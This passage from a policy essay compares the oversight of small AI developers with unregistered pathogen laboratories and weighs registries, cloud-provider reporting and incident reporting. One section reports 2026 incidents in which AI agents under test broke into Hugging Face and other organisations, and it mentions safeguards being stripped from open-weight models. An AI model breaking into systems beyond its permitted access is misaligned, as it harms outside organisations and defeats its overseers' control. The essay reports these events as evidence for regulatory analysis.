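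Even a lag several times longer would be much shorter than the 2.1 years it takes for the compute needed for a given capability to fall tenfold, if it falls threefold a year. A small developer therefore does not have to wait for training to require less compute. It can download a model that another developer trained and adapt it using far less compute than any of the thresholds. If one of these laws covers the original developer, that developer may have to publish a report on the model, but the reporting rules do not require it to list the people who download it.

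## Would small AI developers go unseen as unregistered laboratories do?

Some small AI developers would go unseen for much the same reason as unregistered laboratories, because their legal duties depend on crossing a threshold and they judge for themselves whether they have crossed it. A company that trains a very large model from scratch is hard to miss, since it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but one that adapts another developer's published model needs far less of both and may be harder to find than a laboratory.

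It is less clear that it would matter if small developers went unseen. The best-known AI accidents of 2026 happened at the largest developers, which regulators already knew about. But accidents at large developers are also the most likely to become public.

### Earlier comparisons with the select-agent rules

Several authors have compared AI regulation with the Federal Select Agent Program, mostly treating the program as an example to follow. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites it as one of the few cases in which the US government requires approval during development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, examines the program's rules because they cover possession and use. A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, tries to apply the biosafety manual's risk criteria to AI, suggesting, for instance, that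 a model's ability to copy itself might correspond to a pathogen's ability to spread.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) make the fullest comparison in *Catching bugs*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and conclude that the US Federal Select Agent Program is a good precedent for licensing high-risk AI development. The programme had about 300 registered entities in 2016, and it suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 to 2016. Between 2014 and 2021 it refused eight of the 20 requests it received for restricted experiments.

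These figures show that the programme sometimes stops work at laboratories it knows about, but not how many accidents this prevented. The study also relies on interviews with three former CDC officials, who may have thought well of a system they helped run.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya criticise the programme for regulating a list of known pathogens, which misses engineered ones, and they prefer Canada's broader licence. They also worry that the exemption for diagnostic laboratories could leave a dangerous agent in an unregistered building. They focus mainly on how well a regulator controls the institutions it covers. Unregistered laboratories raise the separate question of which AI developers a regulator would never hear about.

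### Where the comparison holds

Laboratory and AI oversight both rely on people to declare themselves. A laboratory director knows what is in the freezer and an AI developer knows how much compute it has used, but an official needs some reason to doubt either of them. New York can take action against a large developer that fails to register, but a state spokesperson declined to explain how, according to The Paypers.

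An honest AI developer should find it easier to apply the rule than an honest laboratory does. The developer can calculate its compute from its own records, whereas laboratories have repeatedly found select agents they did not know they had. The exception is a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, because the compute used to train the original model also counts, and the original developer may never have disclosed it.

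Both systems can also leave dangerous work unregistered. A laboratory can work on tuberculosis without registering, for example. Similarly, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, warn that AI systems used in high-risk fields such as biotechnology and nuclear security can pose great risks even if they fall below thresholds for compute, size or training data.

They still defend compute as one of the measures a regulator should use, because it directly affects what a model can do and because they judged in 2024 that capability tests were not yet good enough to replace it. Biologists have faced a similar difficulty. Anderson-Samways and Acharya describe a 2010 National Research Council report on whether officials could replace the select-agent list with predictions from genetic sequences. The committee concluded that it would be decades before anyone could predict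 how dangerous an organism was with enough certainty for regulation. If a model's abilities are as hard to predict before training, compute may be the best trigger available at that stage, even though it is crude.

Some critics of such thresholds do not want to cover more developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large companies rather than to particular models or uses. This would stop a large company from escaping its duties by training a model just under the threshold, and it would deliberately exclude small developers.

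Accidents below the threshold can also go unreported, because the states' reporting duties don't apply there. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU law defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which it treats as separate from the general-purpose models inside them, so a developer of such a model may be unsure what it has to report.

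Finally, nobody knows how many AI developers there are. No US or EU law requires every developer to identify itself, so officials have no list to count from. As with laboratories, they would also have to decide what to count. "AI developer" could mean a company that trains its own models, a company that fine-tunes an existing one, or a student who fine-tunes one over a weekend.

### The records that a large training run leaves

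The comparison is weakest for developers that train large models from scratch. The number of chips they need is:

chips = *C* ÷ (*s* × *T*)

Here *C* is the training compute, *s* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. The table assumes that a run lasts 100 days and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. These are round figures for illustration, and the same run would need fewer chips if they were newer.

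| Training compute | Chips needed | Power | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (state threshold) | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 400 kilowatts | $1.4 million |
| 10²² operations | 3 | 4 kilowatts | $14,000 |

A developer at the state threshold is computing on an industrial scale. The chip seller, the electricity company and any cloud provider (a company that rents out computing power) would have records of it. To hide the computing run, the developer would have to deceive them or own a large part of the supply chain.

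But governments don't automatically see the records that companies keep. A BSL-3 suite also produces building permits, ventilation contracts and equipment invoices, yet the federal government doesn't know how many suites there are because no agency gathers those records. The records for AI should be easier to gather, since only a few companies make advanced chips or rent them out in such numbers, but someone would still have to require it.

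Developers also tend to reveal themselves. A company that wants customers has to advertise, and a developer of open-weight models has to post them online. This is how Epoch AI identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold. The method has the same weakness as searching scientific papers for BSL-3 laboratories. A company that uses a model only for its own work, or sells it privately to a few clients, may have no reason to announce it.

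### Where the records run out

Fine-tuning leaves little of the evidence that training a model from scratch does. The company in the earlier example, which downloaded a frontier model and added 10²⁴ operations of its own, would need about 290 chips for 100 days. That is a sizeable order, but a large cloud provider may have many customers who spend as much for other reasons. A lighter adaptation of 10²² operations would need three chips and about as much power as an electric oven.

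In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this problem to grow. They argue that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, and that malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule. The first argument is strong for small training runs but weak for the largest, which still need enormous sites. The second applies to almost any law, including the select-agent rules, and is a better argument against relying on licences alone than against having them.

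A model is also easy to copy. A pathogen is too, to some extent, but keeping one requires equipment and space. A downloaded model fits on an ordinary storage drive, and its user can send it to another country or run it on rented chips anywhere. Inspectors can seize the samples in an illegal laboratory's freezers, but if they seize a small AI developer's copy of a model, they may have no way to tell how many other copies exist.

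The best chance to intervene on an open-weight model comes before its release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that the decision to release a model used in biology determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards, and that EU law partly exempts openly released models from its requirements. The original developer of a very capable open-weight model will often be large enough for a regulator to find, but the regulator may not see the companies and individuals who later modify the model, perhaps removing its safeguards.

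Small developers therefore differ from one another more than unregistered laboratories do. A start-up that trains a model near the thresholds leaves plenty of evidence for a regulator who asks for it. A company that adapts a downloaded model may leave only a small cloud bill, or no bill if it owns its chips.

### Does it matter if small developers go unseen?

The accidents of 2026 support the view that the danger lies with the largest developers. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Both companies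 were testing some of the most capable models, and few small developers could afford to run so many agents at once.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) satirises the year's events in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, imagining the AI companies as virology laboratories and their models as viruses. A virus escapes from one laboratory into a competitor's, a second laboratory has leaks too, and an imaginary member of the public asks with growing alarm why nobody outside is overseeing them. Rasmussen does not name the companies, but the first two laboratories are recognisably OpenAI and Anthropic. A third and fourth, apparently Google and Meta, then announce breaches. Because the piece is satire, it is poor evidence of what happened at Google or Meta.

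Rasmussen argues that institutions and governments regulate virology at several levels, while AI companies are left to regulate themselves. The contrast is fair for the most dangerous work in each field. A laboratory needs a certificate and an inspection before it may keep anthrax, but no US or EU law requires either before a company trains a frontier model. The contrast is less fair in other respects. Most federal biosafety rules don't apply to a company that studies tuberculosis with its own money, and California already required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents when Rasmussen wrote.

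Her satire also points to a difference between the two fields. The select-agent rules are strictest for the laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens, so the main gap in knowledge is about the other laboratories. In AI, even the developers with the most capable models face fairly light rules. A regulator with a limited budget might do more good by inspecting those developers than by searching for small ones.

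But large developers are the ones whose accidents become known. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was able to notice the intrusion and had a reason to publicise it. Anthropic took more than three months to disclose the earliest of its breaches, and a small company with no security team might never discover one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, takes its entries from news reports, so it contains only what journalists chose to cover. Accident records for laboratories have a similar bias.

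The 2026 accidents are therefore good evidence that large developers can lose control of their systems, but almost no evidence of how often small ones do. Small developers could matter because there are so many of them. If ten large developers each had a 20 per cent chance of an accident in a year, and 2,000 small ones each had a 0.2 per cent chance, the large developers would average two accidents a year and the small ones four. But if an accident at a small developer did a tenth as much harm, the small developers would cause only a fifth as much harm in total as the large ones.

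All of those numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones. Researchers could estimate the harm from studies of what small models can do, but to estimate the number of accidents they would need to know roughly how many small developers there are and what happens at them.

### Proposals for a national registry

The best-known registry proposal would not have covered small developers when it was published. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that governments register models somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The paper cited the registration of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens as a precedent.

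The proposal would make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model above the threshold or to use its services, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. This could work well for a company that sells access to its model, but it would do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it privately, because no seller or customer is involved.

Hadfield and colleagues also argued that registration would help to separate scrupulous developers from those who avoid a simple rule and so deserve closer attention. But officials can only scrutinize developers they have found, and they found the Reedley warehouse by chance. A registry helps officials act against a hidden developer after it is discovered more than it helps them discover it.

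The threshold would also have become outdated. If a government had set it at a level of capability just above GPT-4's, and the compute needed to reach that level had kept falling 2.8-fold a year, a developer could now reach it with about a thirtieth of the compute. A registry designed for a few companies in 2023 might now include many small ones. If the threshold had instead been set as an amount of compute, the registry would have missed developers who reached the same capability with less.

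McKernon and colleagues worked out a more detailed registry design, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators and Hadfield as a co-author. Developers would register before deployment and check their entries twice a year. Those that failed to comply would pay a fine based on their turnover. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet mandatory safety standards, because experts did not yet agree on what good standards were. McKernon and colleagues also advised regulators not to overburden start-ups, and proposed a registration threshold just above the models of the day to keep thousands of low-risk models out.

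The drawbacks they list resemble the objections to registering every laboratory. A registry could leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and frequent reporting could slow developers down and overwhelm the officials who read the reports. Developers might also file inaccurate entries unless they faced penalties.

### The reporting duty that the United States dropped

The US government briefly had something close to a registry. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models with both civilian and military uses also had to report their training plans, who owned the trained parameters, how they protected those parameters, and the results of safety tests.

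The order produced little evidence about how such a duty works. McKernon and colleagues wrote in September 2024 that no existing model had crossed the threshold, and President Trump revoked the order the following January. Small developers were well below the threshold throughout, so the revocation did not hide any that had been visible.

In June 2026 Trump issued an order creating a voluntary framework for frontier developers to share models with federal evaluators, according to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation. The order, a reduced version of a draft he had withdrawn, forbids officials from reading it as permission to require licences or advance approval.

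### Resilience instead of licences

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing even for large developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare AI with nuclear weapons, which states can control to some degree because a weapon requires enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

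They would rather spend the effort on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this includes paying people to find flaws in the software of hospitals, schools and power grids. For biological threats, it includes better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on access to dangerous materials. These measures would help whether an attacker used a large company's model, a small company's model or no model at all.

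Resilience is a good answer to the problem of unseen developers, because a hospital with secure software does not need to know who is attacking it. But resilience takes time and money, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, and they describe the US government's record on it as underwhelming. They also concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

They object to licensing, but they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, a duty to report harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. People who fear AI much more than they do largely agree with them on these measures. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to stop a developer, and a light register would not give it that power.

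### What three remedies would reveal

A government that wanted to know more about small developers could create a simple register of developers below the present thresholds, require cloud providers to report large customers, or require every developer to report incidents. The table applies these measures to three imaginary developers, assuming that cloud providers report any customer who uses at least 10²⁴ operations.

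| Remedy | Start-up training at 10²⁵ operations on rented chips | Company fine-tuning at 10²⁴ operations on its own chips | Person adapting a downloaded model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light register | Yes, if it complies | Yes, if it complies and the duty covers fine-tuning | Probably exempt |
| Reporting by cloud providers | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reporting by all developers | After an accident that it notices and reports | After an accident that it notices and reports | After an accident that the person notices and reports |

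A light register would need only a name, an address, a contact and a sentence about each model. If 5,000 developers each spent two hours a year on it, they would spend 10,000 hours in total, equal to about six full-time jobs. Deciding who must register is harder. A rule that covered everyone who fine-tunes a model would fill the register with students and hobbyists, while one that began just below the present thresholds would miss the developers who are hardest to see.

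Registration could instead depend on what a model is for. China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, covers services of any size that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of release. The EU AI Act provides for a register of systems with high-risk uses, such as education and law enforcement. A US register of models trained for sensitive areas of biology would probably be short. It would include specialised models that the state laws leave out whatever their size, but it would still rely on developers to report honestly.

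Reporting by cloud providers does not depend on the developer's honesty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) proposed that the government track data centres able to train frontier models efficiently. Those data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and check the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute, much as banks check theirs.

Cloud reporting would reveal a start-up that had crossed a threshold without telling the government. But a provider may see only how many chips a customer rents, and the customer could be training a model, running one for the public or forecasting the weather. On the figures in the earlier table, a reporting line at 10²⁴ operations would apply to customers who spend about $1.4 million or more. A line at 10²² would apply to those who spend $14,000 or more, and would expose a great many ordinary businesses to government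 scrutiny to find a few AI developers. Customers could also divide their work between providers, rent chips abroad or buy their own. Cloud reporting is therefore a good way to check on developers near the thresholds, but it would miss many of those far below them.

Incident reporting would cost a developer almost nothing in a year without accidents. It would also cover developers that the other two measures miss, if they noticed the accident and obeyed the law. The Institute for Law & AI values reporting duties because they let regulators learn about dangerous models they would otherwise know nothing about.

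Two proposals from biosafety suggest how to design a reporting system for small AI developers. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* calls for a central registry of accidents and near misses involving AI in biology. It would build on existing systems, such as the select-agent programme's, and include more institutions. Lingenfelter (2026), in *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook*, writes only about biological research, but his argument also applies to AI developers. He wants every institution that works with biological hazards to have the same minimum duties, whoever funds it, and wants reporting systems to serve mainly to help others learn from failures. Small developers would have more reason to report a failure if they expected help rather than a fine.

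Incident reports alone would not show how common accidents are. Canada can calculate a rate for its laboratories because it knows how many licences it has issued. If small AI developers reported 20 accidents in a year, officials would not know whether there were 200 developers or 20,000. A light register would give them the number of developers, at least of those who comply, so incident reporting and a register would be more useful together.

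Several bills in Congress would require AI developers to report incidents, but none has become law, according to Tam. Connecticut's narrower approach requires internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. At a small AI company, an employee may be the only person able to report an accident that the owner would rather keep quiet. A cleaner similarly alerted the FBI to the house in Las Vegas.
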